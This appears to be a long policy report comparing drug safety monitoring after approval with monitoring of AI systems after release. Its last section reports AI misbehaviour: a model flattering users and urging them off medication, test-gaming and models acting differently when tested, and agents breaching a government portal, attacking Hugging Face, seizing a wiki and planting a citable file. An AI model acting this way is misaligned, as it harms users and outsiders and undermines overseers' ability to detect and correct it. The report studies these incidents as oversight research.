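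The spontaneous reports were hard to interpret because diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea can all contribute to NAION and are common among people who take these drugs. Animal studies revealed no mechanism. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, told PhillyVoice that the data do not establish cause and effect (*GLP-1 drugs must now carry warning labels*, 2026). Lilly pointed out that the FDA had cited no findings specific to its drugs.

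A label warning doesn't require proof that a drug causes harm, though Novo is right that nobody has proved the link. The FDA's trial figures would mean about 260 extra cases for every 10 million people taking the drugs for a year, and the European estimate would mean about 1,000. Neither estimate is a reason for most patients to stop treatment, and two American societies of eye specialists said in August 2026 that the overall risk was low.

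The warning could still help someone who has already lost sight in one eye. FOX 5 New York's *What is NAION?* notes that such patients are at much higher risk of losing sight in the other, and the EMA advises them to stop semaglutide. Since adding a line to a label takes so little effort, the EMA made the better decision, although the FDA had more evidence when it finally acted.

### Overdue studies

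Hilzenrath reported in September 2026 that hundreds of the postmarket studies the FDA had ordered for drugs and devices were delayed, some by more than a decade. The avacopan study is one of the delayed studies.

Steven Woloshin and colleagues checked 614 studies the FDA had ordered in 2009 and 2010 and found that 20% had never started and 9% were delayed, according to Reuters' *Many drug companies fail to conduct timely safety checks on medicines*. The FDA replied that 88% of its requirements were on their original schedules as of 2015. That figure covered requirements from all years, and a study can be on schedule without having produced results. Woloshin's team also thought some of the schedules were too long.

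The public records are not fully reliable either. They listed a thyroid cancer registry for the diabetes drug Victoza as delayed, and Woloshin's team said the drug's maker had submitted no plan for the registry. The company replied that enrolment had begun in 2012 and that it had interviewed 996 patients.

Other delays are harder to excuse. When the FDA approved the multiple sclerosis drug fingolimod, it told Novartis to test a lower dose, which might cause fewer side effects. More than six years later, the trial was unfinished. Novartis blamed slow recruitment, while its annual sales of the drug reached $2.8 billion. Fingolimod also had more safety alerts than any other drug in the Spanish study.

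Companies have also been slow to confirm the benefits of drugs with accelerated approval. NPR's *5 things to know about the FDA's flawed approach* (2022) found that 50 confirmatory studies, 42% of those outstanding, had started more than a year after approval or had not started. Four had not started after more than ten years. In Downing's cohort, these drugs had about twice the rate of safety events that other drugs had, so patients may wait years to learn whether a drug has the expected benefit when its known risks are more likely than usual to change.

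### Withdrawn in one country, on sale in another

Most withdrawals are not worldwide. Of the 462 products in the 2016 review, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. The painkiller metamizole is an extreme case. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with changed labels.

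African countries withdrew fewer products than countries on other continents and often acted later. Onakpoya and colleagues cite WHO figures showing that 39% of African countries lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines. However, their comparison assumes that a product withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across that continent, and some of these products may never have been sold in much of Africa.

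Governments use national lists of essential medicines to decide what to pay for. In *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019) found that 136 of 137 lists included at least one drug that another country had withdrawn. The median number of such drugs per list was five.

This sounds worse than it is, because Charles and colleagues also counted drugs that a country had refused to approve, such as the common painkiller diclofenac, which Norway turned down in 1987 and approved in 2006. Some lists were also years out of date, and a drug on a list may not be in use. The 11 drugs that were still listed somewhere after being withdrawn worldwide are more worrying. Lesotho's 2005 list included fenfluramine, and Syria's 2008 list included rofecoxib. Thioridazine, a psychiatric drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm, was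 on 39 lists.

Countries can have good reasons to disagree about withdrawing a product. An illness may be more dangerous in one country than in another, or the safer alternative may cost too much. Poorer countries probably lost lives by following the American decision on RotaShield. Charles and colleagues suggest a single public website where regulators would record their withdrawals. If each entry also gave the reasons, a small agency could check whether they applied to its own patients.

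## Studies of warnings and restrictions: what they change

The FDA's new warning about GLP-1 drugs and sight loss can help only if doctors or patients act on it. Studies of earlier warnings have often found that doctors prescribed the drug less, including, in some cases, to people who needed it, but have seldom found that doctors watched patients more closely. Restricted distribution, under which a pharmacy can refuse to dispense a drug until the patient has had a test, is harder to ignore, but it keeps some patients from getting treatment.

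### Extending the old trend

Regulators can't randomly assign who receives a national warning, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. In an interrupted time series analysis, they fit a line to the figures from before the warning, extend it into the following years and measure how far the actual figures differ from it.

Suppose doctors write 40 prescriptions per 1,000 teenagers in year one and two more each year, reaching 48 in year five. A regulator then issues a warning, and in year six they write 46. The average over the first five years was 44, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 2. If the earlier trend had continued, doctors would have written 50 in year six, so a time-series analysis shows a fall of 4.

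Researchers usually fit the whole series with one equation:

rate = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × after + *d* × years since the warning

Here "after" is 0 before the warning and 1 from then on, and the last term is 0 until the warning. The trend before the warning is *b*, the sudden jump is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, so it can mislead if the trend was already bending. Suppose a suicide rate falls over six years from 10.6 per 100,000 to 9.5, 8.6, 7.9, 7.4 and 7.1. The decline is slowing and will soon end, whatever regulators do. At the end of year six, a regulator issues a warning that has no effect on suicide. A straight line through the first six years gives these results:

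| Year | Actual rate | Rate the line predicts | Apparent excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

In a population of 40 million, the method would wrongly attribute about 2,200 deaths to the harmless warning. Fitting a curve would solve the problem here, but real rates vary from year to year, and a bend can be hard to see until later. A sudden change right after a warning is therefore better evidence than a gap that widens over many years. A comparison group also helps if the warning doesn't affect it.

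### The trials behind the antidepressant warning

In October 2003, the FDA told doctors that trials of several antidepressants seemed to show more suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among depressed children on the drugs than among those on placebo (FDA, 2003). The agency then pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants, with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* reports that about 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and that nobody died by suicide.

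The relative risk of suicidality in children and adolescents taking antidepressants was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). For depression alone it was 1.66, according to Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents*. Specialists at Columbia University reclassified the reported events without knowing who had taken which treatment, although pooling the data can't recover events that nobody recorded.

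The absence of suicides does not show that the risk was low. Only about half of the patients took an antidepressant, so by the rule of three, the risk could have been as high as about 1 in 750 over a few months of treatment. By comparison, about 4 in 100,000 American adolescents died by suicide each year at the time. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, add that most of the trials excluded patients who were already suicidal and that participants saw doctors unusually often.

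KFF Health News' *FDA Orders Black Box Warning on Antidepressants’ Suicide Risks for Children* reports that the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. The agency ordered one in October 2004. Doctors could still prescribe antidepressants to children, but the FDA told them to weigh the risk against the child's need and, with the family, to watch the child closely, especially in the first months and when the dose changed.

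In 2007, the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, who worked on the agency's analyses, describe the evidence in a 2026 article for the Cato Institute. In 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 adults, the odds of a suicide attempt among those under 25 were 2.3 times as high on an antidepressant as on placebo. The drugs made no overall difference among people aged 25 to 64, and they seemed to protect those 65 and over. Because the risk falls steadily with age, chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single high figure in one group.

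### Less treatment, but no closer monitoring

In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and judged 11 well enough designed to use. The Hospitalist reported that across these studies, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40% and antidepressant use by 20 to 50%. One of the largest studies covered 11 million young people insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Their visits for depression care fell suddenly by 30 to 40%, and the fall lasted (Medical Xpress, 2022). Depression diagnoses also fell among adults, whom the first warnings did not mention.

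Only one of the 11 studies checked whether doctors monitored young patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warning, and it found no evidence that they did. Howell reports in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* that fewer than 5% of patients were seen as often as the FDA advised, either before or after the warning. HMP Global Learning Network notes that Soumerai's team itself urges caution about a conclusion that depends on one study.

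Critics say the fall in treatment was small, because antidepressant use among adolescents changed by less than one percentage point in a study of 11 American health plans by Lu and colleagues. Lu's team answers that the relative fall was more than 30%, since fewer than 2% of adolescents had been taking the drugs in any quarter. Both descriptions are accurate. If use drops from 2% to 1.3%, 7 fewer adolescents in every 1,000 take the drugs, which is about a third of those who had been taking them.

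It also matters which patients went without antidepressants. *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides* (Spielmans and Parry, 2021) cites a study of 2004 to 2006 which found that adolescents with major depression were treated as often as before, while prescribing fell for those with milder or less specific diagnoses. Another study found that prescribing for young people had recovered by 2009. Lu's team objects that both studies had too little data from before the warning to establish the earlier trend. The objection to their estimates of the fall is fair, but it does little to undermine the finding that prescribing recovered.

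The warning may not have caused the whole fall in prescribing either. News coverage may have contributed, because stories often reported a risk of suicidal thoughts as a risk of suicide. Stone and colleagues also point out that prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, as popular brands lost their patents and companies cut promotional spending by about 35%.

Some teenagers probably lost treatment that would have helped them. *The FDA and ABCs* (Busch, Golberstein and Meara, 2011) used surveys of more than 100,000 adolescents and found that those with probable depression had school grades 0.14 points lower just after the warnings than similar adolescents had just before. The difference is modest, and grades can change for other reasons, but unlike suicide, grades show an effect on living patients within a year or two.

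### Did more young people die?

The claim that the warning caused deaths goes back to a 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues, who reported that American youth suicides rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest yearly rise since 1979. The FDA didn't order the boxed warning until October 2004, so it can't have caused most of that year's deaths. The October 2003 advisory came early enough to have had an effect, but Stone and colleagues say prescribing didn't fall until 2005. The suicide rate hardly changed that year, although Gibbons had predicted a further rise.

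Lu's study of health plans reported more suicide attempts after the warnings, but it used poisonings by psychotropic drugs (those that act on the mind) as a proxy for attempts. Spielmans and colleagues report that this measure captures only 40% of attempts, and that about a third of the American poisonings it counts are not attempts. If 1,000 young people attempted suicide in a year, the measure would record about 400 of them plus 200 other poisonings. If those other poisonings rose to 320, the total would rise by 20% with no change in the number of attempts. Deaths by suicide did not increase in Lu's study.

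Lu's team later applied the method to every American death certificate from 1990 to 2017. The adolescent suicide rate fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002, then rose to 4.4 in 2005 and 7.2 in 2017. The researchers found an immediate increase of 0.49 per 100,000 (0.12 to 0.86) over the earlier trend. They estimated 2,365 extra suicides among adolescents and 3,593 among young adults by the end of 2010. Accidental deaths did not change similarly, so a general rise in violent or sudden deaths is an unlikely explanation.

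These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the decline would have continued. The researchers left out 2003 and 2004, when the FDA was issuing its first advisories, so even the "immediate" jump compares 2005 with a trend extended from 2002. That trend falls by 0.18 a year, or 0.54 over the three years. If the rate would have levelled off at 4.2 without any warnings, the jump disappears. Assuming a level rate from 2005 to 2010 also adds about 2,550 expected deaths, more than the whole excess among adolescents. Nobody knows whether the decline was about to end, but it had to slow at some point, because the trend would reach zero in about 2025.

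The timing after 2005 also fits the theory badly. Stone and colleagues report that antidepressant prescribing to young people fell by about 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, while suicide rates among those aged 15 to 19 fell by 30% for girls and 13% for boys. Part of that fall in suicides may be a return to normal after an unusually bad 2004. But the steep rise in suicide rates among girls began only in 2013 or 2014, when more young people were taking antidepressants than before the warning. Prescriptions for adolescents grew by another 43% between 2016 and 2022.

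Evidence from Europe points the same way, though less clearly. Spielmans told The Carlat Report that prescribing for young people in Britain fell sharply around the time of the American warning, with no rise in suicides. Stone and colleagues add that European labels advise against using antidepressants for depression in under-18s, yet suicide rates among Europeans aged 15 to 19 fell from 2011 to 2022. Khan, a critic of the warning, points out in reply that young Europeans' use of antidepressants rose by 23 to 52% during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the labels had not stopped doctors from prescribing them.

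Stone and colleagues say prescribing can have only a limited effect on the total number of suicides, because only about 30% of people who die by suicide had contact with mental health services in the previous year. However, the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *AFSP Statement on the Importance of Antidepressants and Evidence-Based Treatment* (2026) says three in four had seen a primary care clinician, and these clinicians can also prescribe antidepressants.

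Studies that follow individual patients avoid some of these problems. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, concludes that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase deaths by suicide among the young. But Spielmans and colleagues cite case-control studies that found more suicide attempts and deaths among young users, even after some adjustment. Confounding is severe in all such studies because doctors prescribe antidepressants to the patients they are most worried about.

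The warning therefore describes a real effect, and it probably contributed to a temporary fall in treatment. It may have led to some deaths, but the claim that it caused thousands is much weaker than its supporters suggest.

### The warning today

Soumerai and colleagues want the FDA to reconsider the boxed warning. Lu co-wrote the review, so the team was partly judging its own work. Mad in America (2025), a site critical of psychiatric drugs, objects that the review relies on correlations across populations. Interrupted time series provide stronger evidence than that suggests because they also use the timing of a change, but they can't correct for a poor measure of suicide attempts or a wrong assumption about how the trend would have continued.

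In *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Cato Institute, 2026), Khan, Arora and Prasad argue for moving the risk to a less prominent part of the label. They note that the FDA did this in 2016 for the psychiatric side effects of bupropion when used to quit smoking, after a large trial found no increase in serious cases. In January 2026, the agency asked makers of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to delete a warning about suicidal thoughts entirely, after finding no added risk in 91 trials with 107,910 patients (HealthDay, *FDA Moves to Remove Suicide Warnings From GLP-1 Weight Loss Drugs*, 2026).

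By contrast, the trials of antidepressants in young people did find a risk. Stone and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep the warning prominent. If a teenager becomes suicidal two weeks after starting a drug, a doctor who doesn't know about the side effect may assume the depression is getting worse and raise the dose. This is a good argument for telling doctors about the risk, but the monitoring study found little evidence that the boxed warning has changed what they do.

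The warning still covers patients up to age 24, and the FDA faces pressure to add another. In March 2026, the Associated Press' *Top FDA drug official is trying to hire a friend* (2026) reported that the agency was considering a petition for a boxed warning about antidepressants in pregnancy. Outside experts called the evidence flimsy and feared that women would stop treatment they needed, which is a reasonable fear given the experience with teenagers.

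Britain is also strengthening its warnings about antidepressants. On October 15, 2026, the MHRA (2026) announced new patient information. According to Origo's *Komoly kockázatai lehetnek ennek a gyógyszernek, figyelmeztetnek az orvosok* (2026), the leaflets will carry boxed warnings and should appear in 2027, and doctors will have to discuss suicidal thoughts with patients when treatment starts or the dose changes. If doctors actually have these conversations, requiring them when the risk is highest seems more promising than a boxed warning alone.

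### Warnings that doctors overlooked

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, especially in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998, the FDA strengthened the label and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Walter Smalley and colleagues compared prescriptions at three sites from the year before and the year after, covering more than 20,000 users in each year.

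| Site | Users who should not have had cisapride, year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 24% |
| Second | 30% | 28% |
| Third | 60% | 58% |

The new label reduced the number of unsuitable patients taking the drug by about 20 per 1,000 users, but between 240 and 580 per 1,000 were still taking it. A doctor may not know what a colleague has prescribed, and patients who feel well have no reason to mention it. The manufacturer ended ordinary American sales in July 2000.

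Before troglitazone was withdrawn, the FDA recommended liver tests for patients taking it, and these depended on doctors in the same way. David Graham and colleagues examined the records of about 7,600 patients in a large American health plan. Before the FDA recommended testing, 15% had a liver test when they started the drug, compared with 45% after four rounds of warnings. But only a third of this last group had a test after a month, and 13% after five months. Fewer than 5% of patients had every recommended test in their first three months.

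Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or groups of drugs. A third of the studies were about antidepressants. When the FDA advised closer monitoring, doctors generally prescribed the drug less and increased testing only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often affected others. Warnings about a single drug reduced use more than warnings about a whole class, presumably because doctors could switch to a similar drug.

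This pattern makes sense, because a doctor can avoid a drug with one decision but has to remember a test every month. But it doesn't hold for every warning. Boxed warnings about antipsychotics for people with Parkinson's disease and about drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children did not reduce use of those drugs, perhaps because the warnings attracted less news coverage than the one on antidepressants.

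### Restricted distribution

Restricted distribution makes some of these steps compulsory. The table shows four American programmes.

| Drug | Use | Harm | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A complication of leprosy; multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | Birth defects | Registration, contraception, pregnancy tests, at most four weeks' supply |
| Isotretinoin | Severe acne | Birth defects | Registration, contraception, monthly pregnancy tests |
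| Clozapine (until 2025) | Schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped | Loss of infection-fighting white blood cells | Regular blood tests, reported to a central registry |
| Mifepristone | Ending early pregnancy | Serious bleeding or infection | Certified prescribers and pharmacies, signed patient agreement |

The FDA first approved thalidomide in 1998, almost 40 years after Frances Kelsey had withheld approval. The programme that controlled its distribution registered roughly 124,000 patients in about six years. Nearly all of the positive pregnancy tests it recorded were false positives. In South America, where controls on thalidomide for leprosy were looser, researchers identified 34 children born after 1965 with thalidomide injuries.

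The American programme had an easier task than its record suggests, because only about 6,000 of its patients were women who could become pregnant. Isotretinoin is a harder test of such a programme, since many of its users are young women. In 2006, the FDA replaced an earlier programme for the drug with a stricter one called iPLEDGE. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente in California found 3.11 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the earlier programme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE.

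If that difference is real, iPLEDGE prevents about one exposed pregnancy per 2,300 courses. But the study covered fewer than 10,000 courses, and by the usual sample-size formula it would have needed about 233,000 under each programme for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. It also compared two sets of restrictions, so it can't show how many pregnancies there would be without restrictions.

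Reports to the FDA of pregnancies among isotretinoin users peaked at 768 in 2006, then fell to between 218 and 310 a year from 2011. The peak was probably partly because iPLEDGE made pregnancies more likely to be reported. The later fall is encouraging, though the reports don't show how many women took the drug. The programme also takes up patients' time, and some lose access altogether. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and pharmacists were locked out, and people had to interrupt their treatment.

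The best evidence that compulsory testing can save lives comes from clozapine. If doctors stop the drug when the white blood cell count begins to fall, the patient usually recovers. Among 99,502 Americans who took clozapine between 1990 and 1994, 382 lost nearly all of these cells and 12 died. The manufacturer's researchers calculated that without the testing programme there would have been 995 cases and 149 deaths. Their estimate of 137 lives saved is probably too high, because it uses death rates from earlier years, when doctors had less experience treating the condition. The manufacturer also had an interest in showing that the drug could be used safely. Even so, testing probably prevented dozens of deaths.

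The blood-testing requirement kept some people with severe schizophrenia from ever receiving clozapine. The drug often works when others have failed, and in a large trial it reduced suicidal behaviour more than a competing drug did. Most of the dangerous falls in white blood cell counts occur in the first months of treatment, yet patients needed monthly tests for as long as they took the drug, and a missing result could stop a pharmacy from dispensing it.

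The FDA ended the clozapine programme in June 2025. The label still carries a boxed warning and recommends blood tests, but pharmacies no longer need to see the results. The agency's decision is reasonable if doctors keep testing during the early months. The troglitazone figures are a reason to check that they do, although psychiatrists have had 35 years of practice at testing patients on clozapine.

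The dispute over mifepristone is about how patients obtain it. In January 2023, the FDA stopped requiring that the drug be dispensed in person, which allowed doctors to prescribe it by video or telephone and pharmacies to post it. A federal appeals court restored the requirement on May 1, 2026. Two weeks later, the Supreme Court voted 7 to 2 to keep telehealth and postal access while the case continues, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The FDA is also reviewing the drug's safety and may change the restrictions on it.

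By the end of 2022, the agency had received 32 reports of deaths among about 5.9 million American users, or 1 in 184,000. The drug did not necessarily cause all of these deaths. Spontaneous reports like these can't show whether in-person dispensing made treatment safer.

Canada provides a better comparison, because it removed its special restrictions on mifepristone in November 2017 and let doctors and pharmacies handle it like other prescription drugs. In Ontario, the share of abortions done with medicines then rose from 2.2% to 31.4%. Complications occurred in 0.74% of all abortions before the change and 0.69% after, and severe complications in 0.03% before and 0.04% after. These figures suggest that the restrictions had limited access without making abortion noticeably safer, though follow-up care may be easier to get under Ontario's public health system than in parts of the United States.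 The American case also depends on the FDA's legal powers and on state abortion laws, which safety data can't settle.

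## Monitoring of AI systems after release

AI should in some respects be easier to monitor after release than medicine. An AI company can record every conversation, whereas a drug company seldom knows what happened to a particular patient. An AI company can also replace a faulty model for every user within hours, unless it has let people download their own copies. A pharmacy can refuse to dispense a drug, but nobody can change the tablets patients already have at home. However, AI companies hold most of the records and usually decide for themselves when to act on them.

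### What clean tests leave open

Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times and never sees a dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A drug that harmed none of 10,000 trial patients could still harm up to about 3,000 of 10 million users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people send deployed models billions of queries a day, so the gap between testing and use is larger for AI than for drugs.

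Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test. A model can refuse a question 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time, so they measured how likely each question was to produce one. They then looked at how the risk from the worst question grew as they added more questions. If *p* is the chance that the riskiest of *n* questions produces a harmful answer, −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

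| Number of questions | −ln *p* | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A company that had tested 1,000 questions could measure the first two rows and predict the others.

The researchers tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, partly with questions about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts with that margin are useful but imprecise, since the true figure for a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method relies on the ten riskiest questions in the test and assumes that later questions will resemble the tested ones, which would not hold for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

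OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tried a more realistic test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply, to forecast how it would behave after release. Models, unlike drugs, sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and this method reduces that problem. After each release, the researchers compared their forecasts with the new model's actual behaviour.

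For the model GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For 11 of the 20, their forecasts were more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same, but overall they were no better. They did better where the rate had changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, which in a billion replies would be 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this error, which shows why such forecasts can't replace monitoring after release.

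### What users and newspapers report

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that the model was agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI reversed the update about a week after releasing it.

These complaints worked much like spontaneous reports about a drug, although nobody had set up a system to collect them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the fault seemed to affect everyone and produced examples people wanted to share. A fault that harmed only people with a rare illness would be much less likely to attract attention. Dai and colleagues know of no widely used public system that collects users' reports about a particular AI system and analyses them together, as the American vaccine database does.

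Public databases of AI incidents exist, but they mostly collect news stories. The AI Incident Database lists a break-in to an Australian government website by an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser. It also lists a consultant's report that reportedly cited works that don't exist. Each counts as one incident, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of the harm done.

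Recorded AI incidents are also rising. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and argue that safety work is falling behind the spread of AI. These counts alone can't establish that safety work is falling behind, because they don't account for how much people use AI. From 2024 to 2025, incidents per use fell by 22% if use doubled, but rose by 24% if use grew by a quarter. Changes in news coverage could also affect the count even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

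Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an AI incident database against better records. California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and to report how many miles their cars drive each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. The database gained at most four incidents a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. When the researchers used each source to sort the months into stages, such as "rapid expansion", the stages matched 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

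Mileage is also needed to judge how risk changed over time, because a raw count of incidents doesn't account for how much the cars were driven. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the incidents. But if the rate weren't changing, a trend at least that strong would arise by chance about 27% of the time, so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

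For most AI systems, outsiders have no measure of use as good as miles driven. Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) from the number of "stars" programmers had given eight tools on the website GitHub. Stars measure programmers' interest, and a criminal can make a thousand fake videos without giving a tool a star.

### Logs, trials and outside access

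Company logs can supply the missing rate because they record both the failures and the total number of replies. OpenAI calculated such a rate, 35.2 per 100,000, but relied on another model to judge which replies counted as misbehaviour. The study also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's programming tool, so its rates may not apply to those uses.

Outsiders usually can't repeat such a study because they can't see the logs. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still informative. Independent researchers could therefore test a new model on realistic conversations, but they would need the company's records to count its failures after release.

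Even complete logs leave out much of what happens to users. If a man stops taking his heart medicine on a chatbot's advice and dies a month later, the log may show only that he stopped sending messages. A hospital record would show the death but not the conversation. To find such cases, researchers would need to link the two records, with strong privacy protection.

AI companies can run randomised studies more easily than drug companies can, because they can give an update to a random share of users. OpenAI ran such a test before the GPT-4o release, and the company reported that the users who tried the update seemed to like it. A trial can miss a harm that it doesn't measure, as with vaginal mesh.

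Researchers from MIT and OpenAI measured possible harm more directly in 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT over four weeks, varying the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. People who used it more tended to be lonelier at the end. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Every group used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who didn't use it.

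AI has no general equivalent of an implant registry, which would record which organisations use each model and track the results. Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that even in medicine, only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

The AI incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026 happened during companies' own training and testing, not public use. A drug trial can injure its volunteers but seldom harms anyone else. An AI agent with internet access can affect outsiders before anyone has approved its release, and monitoring that starts at release would miss those effects.

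In June, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct much of what followed.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | 0 |
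| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | August 12 | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 84 |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 85 |
| Agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | September 15 | 89 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | September 19 | 93 |
| Prime minister announces it | Late September | About 14 weeks |

The longest delay was before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company had the logs but found the breach only when it reviewed old training runs after a separate incident in July. That review covered 50 petabytes of data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI now says its monitoring would alert staff to such activity, though outsiders can't easily check this.

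The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI knew which agency its model had entered. It waited, then wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. US drug companies have 15 days to report a suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

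Early information can be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its later public statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), said the model had retrieved some. A quick warning followed by a correction would still have let the agency close the portal weeks sooner. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records.

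The July incident became public much faster because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. The people affected by an AI system may therefore notice harm before its developer does, much as doctors often notice a drug's harm before its maker acknowledges it.

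OpenAI did not promptly disclose some other incidents. Its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring, and the company knew but chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. On September 16, the company also disclosed that a model had uploaded a file to the internet about 11 months earlier, in October 2025, so that it could cite the file as a source. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late.

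OpenAI made that disclosure under a new voluntary framework. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reported that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12, but set no timetable for complex ones. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have no deadline. A thorough investigation of a complex case takes time, but OpenAI could publish a short first notice quickly. The company also says its published reports don't show how often misbehaviour occurs.

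### Which reporting rules are binding

Some governments do require AI companies to report incidents. The table shows the main rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Place | Duty to report | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents, without undue delay | August 2, 2025 | Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can impose fines and require a maker to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
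| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

As of December 2026, the European and Californian duties are binding, but New York's has not yet started. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for California's governor, said that Illinois was considering a bill in June 2025 to increase transparency about companies' safety measures. It also recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after release.

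Separate European rules cover high-risk uses of AI. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

A binding rule helps only if it covers the incident, and Williams and Scurrell criticise the high thresholds in the European and Californian laws. California's definition mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophe, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary EU code that sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that those deadlines did not apply to an event like the one at the German wiki.

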